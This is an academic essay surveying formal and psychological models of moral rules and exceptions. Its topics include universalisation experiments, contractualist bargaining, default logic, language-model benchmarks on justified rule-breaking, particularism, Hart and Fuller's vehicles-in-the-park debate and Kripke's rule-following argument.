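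From four training cases, the Andersons' program MedEthEx learned a principle for when a health care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or mean losing a great benefit. This principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. In default logic, by contrast, someone has to supply the priorities. The Andersons later generalised the method in a program called GenEth, and a panel of ethicists agreed with its answers about 88% of the time.

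The programs show that a few examples can determine how to trade off duties if someone has already turned each case into numbers. But most of the moral difficulty lies in deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and the user has to decide that before the program starts. The Andersons also departed from Ross, who doubted that any general principle could replace judgement about the particular case.

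### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Many people criticise small offences by asking "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) turned this question into a model in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act, because asking what would happen if everyone actually did it gives absurd results. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, for example, but it isn't wrong to be one. Few people want to be dentists, so no harm comes from everyone feeling free to become one.

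Let *n*ᵢ be the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and let *U*(*n*) be the total welfare when *n* people do it. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)) + β))

Here τ measures how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β measures any general leaning towards or against acceptance. With τ = 1 and β = 0, an act that would lower welfare by 2 if everyone felt free to do it has a 12% chance of seeming acceptable, and one that would raise welfare by 2 has an 88% chance.

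The experiments used threshold problems, in which an act is harmless until too many people do it. In the main story, John is one of 20 people fishing in a lake, and a powerful new hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if one or two people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he would harm no one by using it. The number of people who would like to use it varies between versions. Other versions removed the threshold, or put John in a tour boat, so that a collapse of the fish population would hurt the fishermen but not him.

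| Comparison | Acceptable if harmless when universalised | Acceptable if harmful when universalised |
|---|---|---|
| nobody else wants the hook, or everybody does | 76% | 44% |
| no threshold, or a threshold | 93% | 51% |
| tour boat: few are interested, or many are | 71% | 42% |

John's own act has the same consequences in both cases of the first comparison, so a simple outcome-based theory can't explain the difference. In the second comparison, the neighbours' attitudes were the same in both versions, which is evidence against the theory that people merely copy their neighbours' disapproval. The tour boat case shows that participants cared about everyone's welfare, not just about whether John's plan would defeat itself.

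But most people don't seem to reason this way. When 350 participants each judged the story at six levels of interest, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. Only the other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where harm would begin if everyone were free to do the same. Levine and her colleagues had excluded half the participants in that study, and nearly two-fifths in the first, for failing control questions. Some exclusions were necessary, since anyone who doubts that the others will leave the hook alone is judging a different story, but the percentages therefore describe only people who accepted some unusual premises.

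The evidence about children is weaker. Children aged 4 to 11 heard about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In the first version they heard, they were more likely to approve if no other child wanted a stone. But when children heard both versions, 79% gave the same answer to each, 14% changed in the predicted direction, and 6% changed in the opposite direction.

The model's result also depends on how the principle is described. John's could be "anyone may use the hook", "anyone may use it in July" or "anyone named John may use it", and only the first would empty the lake. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how people choose among such descriptions. A model used to justify exceptions badly needs that explanation, because anyone can describe their own case narrowly enough to make it seem harmless.

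### Who may jump the queue

Queues are useful for studying exceptions because nearly everyone knows the rule and has seen people break it for good reasons. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) reports judgements from 403 people about cutting in line in places such as a deli, an airport and outside a bathroom. The stories varied how long the person would delay others, how badly off she would be if she had to wait, and whether she wanted the main service or something minor. According to *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), only 5% of the people asked would let a passenger whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front, while 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first. No single exception explains all the answers. For example, an exception for anyone who doesn't want the main service would leave out a person with an emergency who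 may need that service.

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested universalisation without telling participants what would happen if everyone broke the rule. They made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to get it sooner. The maps had different numbers of wells, ponds and narrow paths. On some maps everyone could leave the queue without trouble, while on others they would block each other. One group of 49 people rated the line-leaver's conduct, and another group of 50 estimated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave. A computer also simulated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave.

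The simulation matched the second group's estimates well, with a correlation of 0.84. Kwon and colleagues then predicted the first group's moral ratings from universalisability and four measures of actual outcomes, such as total time saved and the number of places others lost. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalisability. Universalisability significantly predicted the ratings of 64% of individual participants.

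This is fairly good evidence that people consider hypothetical consequences as well as actual ones. The separate weights of the other measures are less reliable, because the model has five overlapping measures and only 39 maps. For example, the coefficient for total delay caused to others changes sign when total welfare is removed from the model.

No participant condemned every case of leaving the line. That may be because on some maps the character goes to a different pond and delays nobody, which hardly counts as cutting in line. All the participants spoke English, and all but one had grown up in the United States. A newer study, *How universal is universalization?*, was designed to test the idea in other countries.

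### Agreements that nobody makes

Universalisation involves imagining that everyone is free to act in a certain way. A more specific method is to imagine the people involved in a particular case negotiating. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) calls this virtual bargaining and treats it as a form of contractualism, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to.

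In the first study, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one condition a threat to Hank's son replaced the money. The acts ranged from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Each of 360 participants judged ten acts at one level of offer, and another 100 people estimated the least money that would persuade an owner to agree to each act. Participants found an act more acceptable when the offer was larger, and less acceptable when the estimated compensation was higher. We would expect this pattern if they were considering whether Hank could pay his neighbour enough to get the neighbour's consent.

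A utilitarian who added up gains and losses would show the same pattern, but the theories differ about what Hank owes afterwards. If only the total matters, Hank may keep the whole million after painting his neighbour's $50 mailbox. He has to share the money, or at least pay for the damage, if the act is permissible only because his neighbour would have consented to it.

Of the participants, 59.7% judged every act they saw unacceptable, so virtual bargaining describes at most a minority of them. Perhaps the others wouldn't break a property rule for any price, or perhaps they thought Hank should ask his neighbour first. In real life he usually could, and an imagined agreement is a poor substitute for a real one.

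### Choosing how to decide

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose that people choose among rules, universalisation and bargaining by weighing effort against accuracy. The ideal answer is what everyone affected would agree to after unlimited discussion, and each method approximates it with less effort. Rules take the least effort because they store the results of earlier agreements.

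Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give this choice a formula. A decision maker picks the method *m* that maximises

E[∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)]

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method recommends, Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The symbol ∏ means multiplying everyone's gains together, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining. Multiplication favours balanced gains: if two people can gain 5 each or 9 and 1, the products are 25 and 9, although the sums are equal.

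The formula generalises the small model above, with mutual benefit in place of "right" and "wrong", but it has a technical flaw. In Nash's theory, the units used to measure each person's welfare don't matter. Doubling all the numbers for Ana's welfare doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. In this formula, that change doubles the products but not the cost of thinking, so an arbitrary choice of units can determine whether she should deliberate. Levine and her co-authors call the formula one way of stating the problem. A better version would put benefits and costs on the same scale.

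Some evidence suggests that people adjust their effort to the stakes. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that higher stakes led people to use a more effortful method instead of a general rule. Their results for language models were mixed.

Critics have questioned how much the theory explains. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that people's moral judgements about animals and future generations are hard to explain by agreement. A cow can't bargain, and imagining that it could requires some prior view about how much its interests count. The principle of saving effort also doesn't depend on contractualism,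 since a utilitarian could use it to choose among low-effort ways of estimating total welfare, as Levine and colleagues accept.

### The limits of moral computation

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask what makes a moral problem expensive to solve in the first place. They describe a problem as a network of people or groups and the relations between them. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people and relations that a decision maker represents. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead she follows the consequences. In their simplest model she has a fixed budget *B* and must satisfy

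α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

where α and β are positive and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of thinking ahead. The more people she considers, the less far ahead she can look.

Suppose the budget is 840 and α, β and *p* are all 1. If Ana considers only herself and Ben, there are two people and one relation, so *b* is 3 and she can look 279 steps ahead. If she considers all 20 tenants and every pair among them, *b* is 210 and she can look only three steps ahead. Relations cause most of the increase, which is one reason it is much easier to settle things with one neighbour than with a whole building.

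Kanwal and colleagues measure "moral regret", the gap between the results of the best possible action and those of the action a limited reasoner chooses. In their example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation in a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. If she looks two steps ahead, sanctioning the connector along with the extremists seems best. If she looks ten steps ahead, she foresees a backlash and finds it better to sanction only the extremists. A moderator who puts the connector in the same category as the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead she looks, because she can't treat them differently.

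A rule of thumb can fail because it ignores later effects or because it groups together people who need different treatment. More thinking fixes the second problem only if it includes finer distinctions between people.

Kanwal and colleagues then treat the main ethical theories as strategies suited to different limits on computation. Utilitarianism considers many people fairly shallowly, while rule-based ethics saves effort by removing options. They rightly call these descriptions caricatures. Their model begins with a "true" moral value that adds up welfare over people, relations and time, and they judge every strategy by that standard. Ross would not accept that his duty to keep a promise is a low-effort estimate of this sum. The model is more useful for explaining why people who share an aim still disagree.

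It also leaves open how anyone could find the best division of effort. Calculating regret requires the ideal answer, which a limited reasoner can't work out. People must instead learn from experience which kinds of case benefit from more thought, and that knowledge is itself a set of rules of thumb.

### Language models and justified exceptions

Early language models were bad at making exceptions. Jin and colleagues built a test called MoralExceptQA from 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. They invented the camp rule so that models couldn't have learned its exceptions. The rule protects children's paintings from water in one version and an art class from noise in another. The correct answer for each case was the one most human participants gave, and the majority allowed the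 violation in 39% of cases.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Errors that wrongly forbade an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "no" | 46.0 | 60.8% | 100% |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 61.3% | 98% |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 99% |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 64.5 | 66.1% | 67% |

Delphi and InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had nearly the same accuracy as a program that forbids everything. The guiding questions covered the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat it, and who would gain or lose. They raised F1 by more than 10 points but accuracy by less than 2, so the model mostly made a mixture of errors instead of being too strict. InstructGPT was worst at identifying purposes, with an F1 score below random guessing. In one case, it classified splashing as forbidden even though there was no art class to disturb that day.

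Like Delphi's verdicts, the majority labels hide disagreement. Only about 70% of participants would let a child being attacked by a bee jump in, but "yes" counts as the correct answer.

Models available in 2025 did much better on a different test. Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the 120 hard cases it would benefit everyone involved. Each of four models answered under four kinds of instruction:

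- With no guidance on how to reason, the models used little computation and were reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases.
- When told to apply rules, they were accurate on easy cases but did poorly on hard ones.
- When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the longest answers.
- When told to choose a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, they tended to be accurate and used less computation than full negotiation.

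The last approach helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most. The results show that these models can follow instructions about how to reason and can often tell when a rule doesn't fit, but not that negotiation leads to better moral judgement. The researchers wrote the answer key and counted an answer as correct if a simulated negotiation would produce it, so the negotiation prompt gave the models the standard used to grade them. A fairer test would use the judgements of people who had never heard of the theory, as MoralExceptQA did. It would also include cases where breaking the rule greatly helps one person and slightly disadvantages another, since most real emergencies are like that.

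### Blending at 5am for a medical reason

Suppose Ana's mother, who is staying with her, has to take a medicine with food at 5am and can swallow only puréed food. Skipping the dose would do her mother 50 units of harm, compared with 5 units for Ben if he is woken.

Under the small model, Ana should stop to think, because the case is clearly unusual and the stakes are high. Wrongly keeping the rule would lose 45 (50 minus Ben's 5), so if the rule is right in only half of such cases, deliberating is worth up to 0.47 × 45, or about 21. The loss from a few seconds of thought is far smaller. On Ross's view, her duty to help her mother outweighs her duty not to disturb Ben, but she owes him an explanation and perhaps a favour.

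The result of universalisation depends on how Ana describes what she is doing. If everyone who wanted a smoothie at 5am felt free to make one, the building would be noisy every morning, whereas if everyone with an urgent medical need felt free to use a blender, it would be noisy a few times a year. The description that includes the medical need seems right because that need is what makes the act important. Adding "and whose name is Ana" would lead to even less noise, but her name has nothing to do with why her mother needs the food.

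To illustrate virtual bargaining, suppose Ana and Ben agree on a rule for the year before either knows who will need an exception. Each would like to blend early on 100 ordinary mornings, when doing so is worth 1 more than waiting. Each also expects two medical mornings, when blending early is worth 50 more than waiting. Being woken has a value of −5 each time.

| Arrangement | Each person's total | Gain over no rule | Product of gains |
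|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | −310 | 0 | 0 |
| always quiet | 0 | 310 | 96,100 |
| quiet except for medical need | 90 | 400 | 160,000 |

They would choose the exception. With these numbers, the product is still higher with the exception even if only Ana ever has medical mornings, although Ben would then do slightly better under the strict rule. Actual consent would settle the matter more simply. Levine and colleagues similarly point out that when a town bans noise after 10pm, enforcing the ban protects nobody if all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party.

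All these calculations assume that Ana must either blend the food at 5am or skip the dose. That may be true on the first morning, but by the second she knows about the medicine and could blend the food the evening before and keep it in the fridge. The quiet rule would then apply again, as it does with the potato masher in the case of the sick child. A bargaining model would not account for this if its designer left the fridge out of the options.

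## What formal models capture and miss in moral reasoning

A designer who leaves the fridge out of a model can add it once someone points it out. Four well-known arguments suggest that formal models also miss things that can't be added this way.

### A reason that changes sides

On most mornings, the fact that a blender would wake Ben is a reason for Ana not to run it. But suppose Ben has an early flight, has asked Ana to make sure he is up, and has slept through his alarm. Then the fact that the blender would wake him is a reason to run it. The usual reason for quiet has disappeared rather than been outweighed.

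Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, defends holism about reasons, the view that the force of any reason can change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Holism conflicts with Ross's view that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Particularists ask how Ross would handle a promise not to keep one's next three promises.

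A defender of principles could write the exceptions into the reason. Ana should keep her word because she promised, what she promised isn't immoral, and nobody forced her. Particularists reply that this list has no obvious end, and that the additions play a different role from the promise. The absence of force is an enabling condition, which lets the promise count in favour of keeping her word but doesn't itself count in favour of it. Dancy concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. Richard Holton defends a milder version of particularism, in which a principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all.

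Horty's reply, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), uses defaults that put other defaults out of play. The case of the early flight needs three:

- WAKE: the blender would wake Ben → Ana does not run it.
- ASKED: Ben asked to be woken → WAKE is out of play.
- HELP: the blender would wake Ben, and he asked to be woken → Ana runs it.

For Horty, a fact is a reason if it is the premise of a triggered default, and an excluded default can't be triggered. On an ordinary morning only WAKE is triggered, so the noise is a reason against blending. When Ben has asked to be woken, ASKED excludes WAKE, and HELP gives Ana a reason to blend. In the sick child example, the reason for quiet still counted but was overridden. Three fixed defaults can turn a reason against an action into a reason for it, so holism alone doesn't show that there are no principles.

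A particularist might object that HELP mixes a reason (the noise would wake Ben) with an enabling condition (he asked). A modeller can separate them by having HELP mention only the noise and using a second default that normally stops HELP from applying. Ben's request then removes the second default.

Dancy answers that principles might be consistent with holism but would then be "cosmic accidents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), his opponents reply that this depends on what makes things good or right. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, and the principle describing this would not be an accident.

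Whether the list of defaults ever ends is a more serious question for a modeller. If only 20 yes-or-no features mattered morally, there would be 2²⁰ possible cases, about a million, and a table could store the right verdict for each. Neither particularists nor their opponents would call that table a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain the verdicts. Particularists can also deny that the number of relevant features is finite. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the features must be finite and interact in regular ways, because otherwise a wise person couldn't judge reliably across new situations. Critics answer that even wise people may fail in a situation unlike any they have met. The critics are probably right, but then a model could also fail in such situations and still judge as well as a wise person.

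One problem for particularism is that if any fact can be a reason in the right context, pain seems to have no more moral importance than the colour of a shoelace. Some particularists therefore say that pain is a "default reason", which counts unless something stops it. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to help. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that default reasons give particularism no special support. Selim Berker raises another problem, which is that if no finite formula leads from reasons to verdicts, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means.

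The particularists' best remaining point is about when deliberation can end. Holton suggested that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. *Another Particularism* accepts that ethics involves principles with exceptions, but denies that a principle can contain such a clause. Default logic has the same difficulty in practice, because a program draws conclusions only from the facts and defaults it has, not from anything its designer left out. It can't determine whether Ana has a fridge, or whether the fridge matters, unless someone has already thought of it.

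### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated the nature of law in the *Harvard Law Review*, using an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, where judges have to use discretion. He later called this feature "open texture", an idea that Bix (1991) traces to Friedrich Waismann and Wittgenstein.

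Better drafting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the definition will include electric wheelchairs. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains that law has to refer mainly to general classes of people, acts and things, and that it works only because people can recognise particular things as members of those classes.

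Fuller thought the difficulty went deeper. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park forbids it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the example to argue that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

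A rule in defeasible deontic logic has the same gap. The condition blend(X) doesn't settle whether a battery-powered milk frother is a blender, so someone has to decide that before the proof can start. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a sensible division of labour for legal AI. A formal checker verifies that an argument covers every required factor in the correct order and that each deductive step is valid, while doubtful classifications are left to judgement. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) follows Hart in using precedents to fill gaps, so a decision about one frother would guide the next.

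A language model can classify the frother without a definition, and some judges have tried using models this way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether more than an hour in a car at 98 degrees Fahrenheit would harm a dog. Supporters hope models will reflect ordinary usage more accurately than a judge with a dictionary. But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that models' interpretations depend heavily on how the question is phrased. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give some implausible answers.

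Newer models may well be steadier, but how much that would help depends on the question. If Ana wants to know whether people would call a frother a blender, a well-tested model could answer about as well as an opinion poll. If people are evenly split, there is no majority view, and a model that has to answer yes or no will give an arbitrary answer.

An ambulance raises a different problem, because nearly everyone would agree that it is a vehicle. A model that perfectly predicts ordinary usage would therefore lead the park keeper to turn it away. The keeper needs to ask whether the rule should apply to ambulances. A model can often answer that sensibly by drawing on what people have written about emergencies and the purposes of rules. But the person who chose that question has already decided that the rule's purpose can override its wording, and the model's training has influenced what it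 treats as the purpose.

A language model supplies some of the judgement that a rule lacks, and the people who choose the model and write the prompt supply the rest. That may be fine for a kitchen robot. It is more worrying in court, where the parties are entitled to hear a judge's reasons and to appeal.

### One past and endlessly many rules

Wittgenstein observed that any course of action can be made to fit some rule. Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. She takes herself to have been using addition, but all her past answers also fit "quaddition":

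*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A woman answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer given what she meant by "+" in the past.

The same question arises for norms. Suppose Ana's building is 40 years old. Her neighbours' conduct so far fits the rule "no blending before seven" just as well as it fits "no blending before seven until the building is 50 years old, and none before nine after that".

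A Bayesian learner prefers the ordinary rule because of its prior, the probabilities it assigns to rules before seeing any data. Suppose the prior halves a rule's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down, and the delayed rule takes 20 more bits. The odds against the delayed rule then start at 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Both rules assign the same probability to what happened each morning so far, so even ten years of observation leave the odds unchanged. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner avoids such rules because its 68 candidate rules don't include them, which amounts to giving them a prior probability of zero.

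The length of a rule also depends on the language used to state it. Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue". If Ana's neighbours had a single word for "seven until the building is 50 and nine after that", the delayed rule would be short, and the ordinary rule would have to mention the building's age. The evidence from the building doesn't favour either vocabulary, even though theirs seems absurd to us.

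A prior solves a practical problem, because a newcomer who generalises in roughly the way her neighbours do will predict their behaviour well. But Kripke asked what makes one way of continuing a rule correct. A prior is a tendency to generalise in a certain way, and Kripke argued that tendencies can't set the standard, because people also tend to make mistakes. If a learner's prior favoured the delayed rule, nothing in Bayes' theorem would show that the prior was wrong. So a prior describes how people generalise and helps explain why they agree, but it doesn't explain what makes a generalisation correct.

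A modeller can reply with Kripke's own solution, which bases correctness on a community's agreement rather than on facts about one person. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying for arithmetic, but it is much more plausible for social norms. If every tenant would still start blending at seven once the building turned 50, and would criticise anyone who insisted on nine, there seems little left to discover about which norm they had. The reply is weaker for moral principles, because a whole community can misapply one. For example, slaveholders who professed that everyone has equal rights agreed with one another that the principle did not cover the people they enslaved.

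The problem also extends beyond moral models. John McDowell used Wittgenstein's discussion to argue that practical wisdom can't be reduced to principles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this argument seems to apply wherever people use concepts or reason. A follower of Kant might be content with moral principles that were no more vulnerable to it than the basic rules of logic.

Getting a machine to learn defaults is also difficult. Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's later book of that name, asked how a learner can tell evidence against a default from an exception to it, and doubted that anyone had a good answer. If Ben blends at 5am one morning, he may have broken the rule or had an excuse, or there may be no such rule. Bayesian learners can assign a probability to each possibility, but only if someone has already listed the possible excuses.

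### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

In experiments that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began in the 1970s, children heard about a child who hits another and about one who breaks a school rule, for instance by calling out in class without raising a hand. The experimenters asked how serious each act was, whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or in another school or country, and why. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that calling out would then be fine. Turiel concluded that people distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights and don't depend on authority, from conventional rules, which do depend on it.

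Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this in 2007. They suspected that the pattern came from a narrow range of schoolyard examples, so they asked adults about more serious harms. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. Participants were more willing to accept this when the story was set 300 years ago, when whipping was customary, than when it was set in the present. In another, military instructors physically abuse trainees, and more participants accepted it when the authorities allowed it. Judgements about serious harm therefore changed with time and authority, although Turiel's theory says that only judgements about conventions should.

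Other studies found the opposite mismatch. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, many participants in Brazil and the United States condemned acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and some thought these acts wrong everywhere. According to Westra and Andrews in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, such findings led many researchers to doubt that moral thinking is a distinct psychological kind.

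Turiel's defenders can reply that permission sometimes changes what an act is. Military trainees have usually volunteered, and harsh treatment may prepare them for capture, so participants may have seen it as closer to painful surgery than to assault. This reply fits the trainees better than the sailor, who didn't agree to be whipped. The evidence seems strong enough to reject a sharp line between the two kinds of rule, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that people usually treat rules against hurting others as less dependent on authority than rules about raising one's hand.

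A formalism can represent Turiel's distinction only if it can represent what happens when someone in authority gives permission.

| Formalism | How it treats hitting and calling out |
|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | both are OB ¬*p*, unless the modeller adds a condition about permission |
| Social Chemistry labels | a worker can choose "morality or ethics" for one and "social norm" for the other, but the labels don't show what permission would change |
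| Default logic | permission puts the rule about calling out out of play and leaves the rule about hitting |
| Bicchieri's expectations | a person may refuse to hit whatever others do, but this concerns other people's conduct and opinions, not authority as such |
| Inverse constraint learning | both are acts that the expert avoids, unless the demonstrations include cases with permission |
| Language models | the verdicts may differ when the prompt mentions permission, which only testing can show |

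Default logic represents the distinction most directly, but it can represent Kelly's results just as easily. A modeller only has to add a default that suspends the rule against whipping on an eighteenth-century ship. Because the logic can fit either pattern, it doesn't explain why rules against hurting people tend to resist permission. Models based on welfare, such as universalisation, offer an explanation. A teacher's permission doesn't make a punch hurt less, so the loss of welfare is the same. These models have more trouble explaining Kelly's results, because a whipping hurts a sailor equally in either century.

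A rule's dependence on authority, its seriousness and its reach across cultures don't always go together, so a designer would do better to record them separately than to label the rule just "moral" or "conventional".

### What formalisation achieves

Formalisation can show that a theory doesn't have the consequences its author intended. Chisholm's four sentences showed this for standard deontic logic. Thomason describes a more recent case, in which Horty formalised David Brink's account of moral conflict and compared it with his own. In some cases Brink's account failed to give the conclusions it should have. Thomason thinks this would have been nearly impossible to notice without the formal comparison.

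Formalizing rival theories can also show that they differ less than they seem to. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. On one view, the duty to help outweighs the promise. On another, the principle about promises contains a clause such as "unless a child needs help", so it doesn't apply and there is no real conflict. Knoks builds a model of each view and proves that the model with weights is equivalent to a part of the model with "unless" clauses. This equivalence covers only what the person ought to do. The two views may still disagree about whether she owes her friend anything afterwards, because on the second view she had no duty to be at the dinner.

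For the model with weights, Knoks had to state the assumption that whenever two rules conflict, one is at least as strong as the other. An informal discussion could easily leave this out. Suppose Ana has made two equally important promises to be in different places at six. Under Knoks's definitions, each promise cancels the other, so she has no obligation to keep either promise in particular, or even to keep at least one of them. Most people would say she should keep at least one. Horty's cautious account gives that answer, because she keeps one promise or the other in each proper scenario. Anyone who dislikes the result in Knoks's model can trace it to the definition of "outweighed" and change that definition.

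Exact models also make predictions that experiments can disprove. The claim that people ask what would happen if everybody did that is so vague that almost no experiment could disprove it. Levine and colleagues' model predicted that verdicts on John's fishing hook would change with the number of neighbours who wanted one. The average verdict changed as predicted, but most participants' own verdicts stayed the same.
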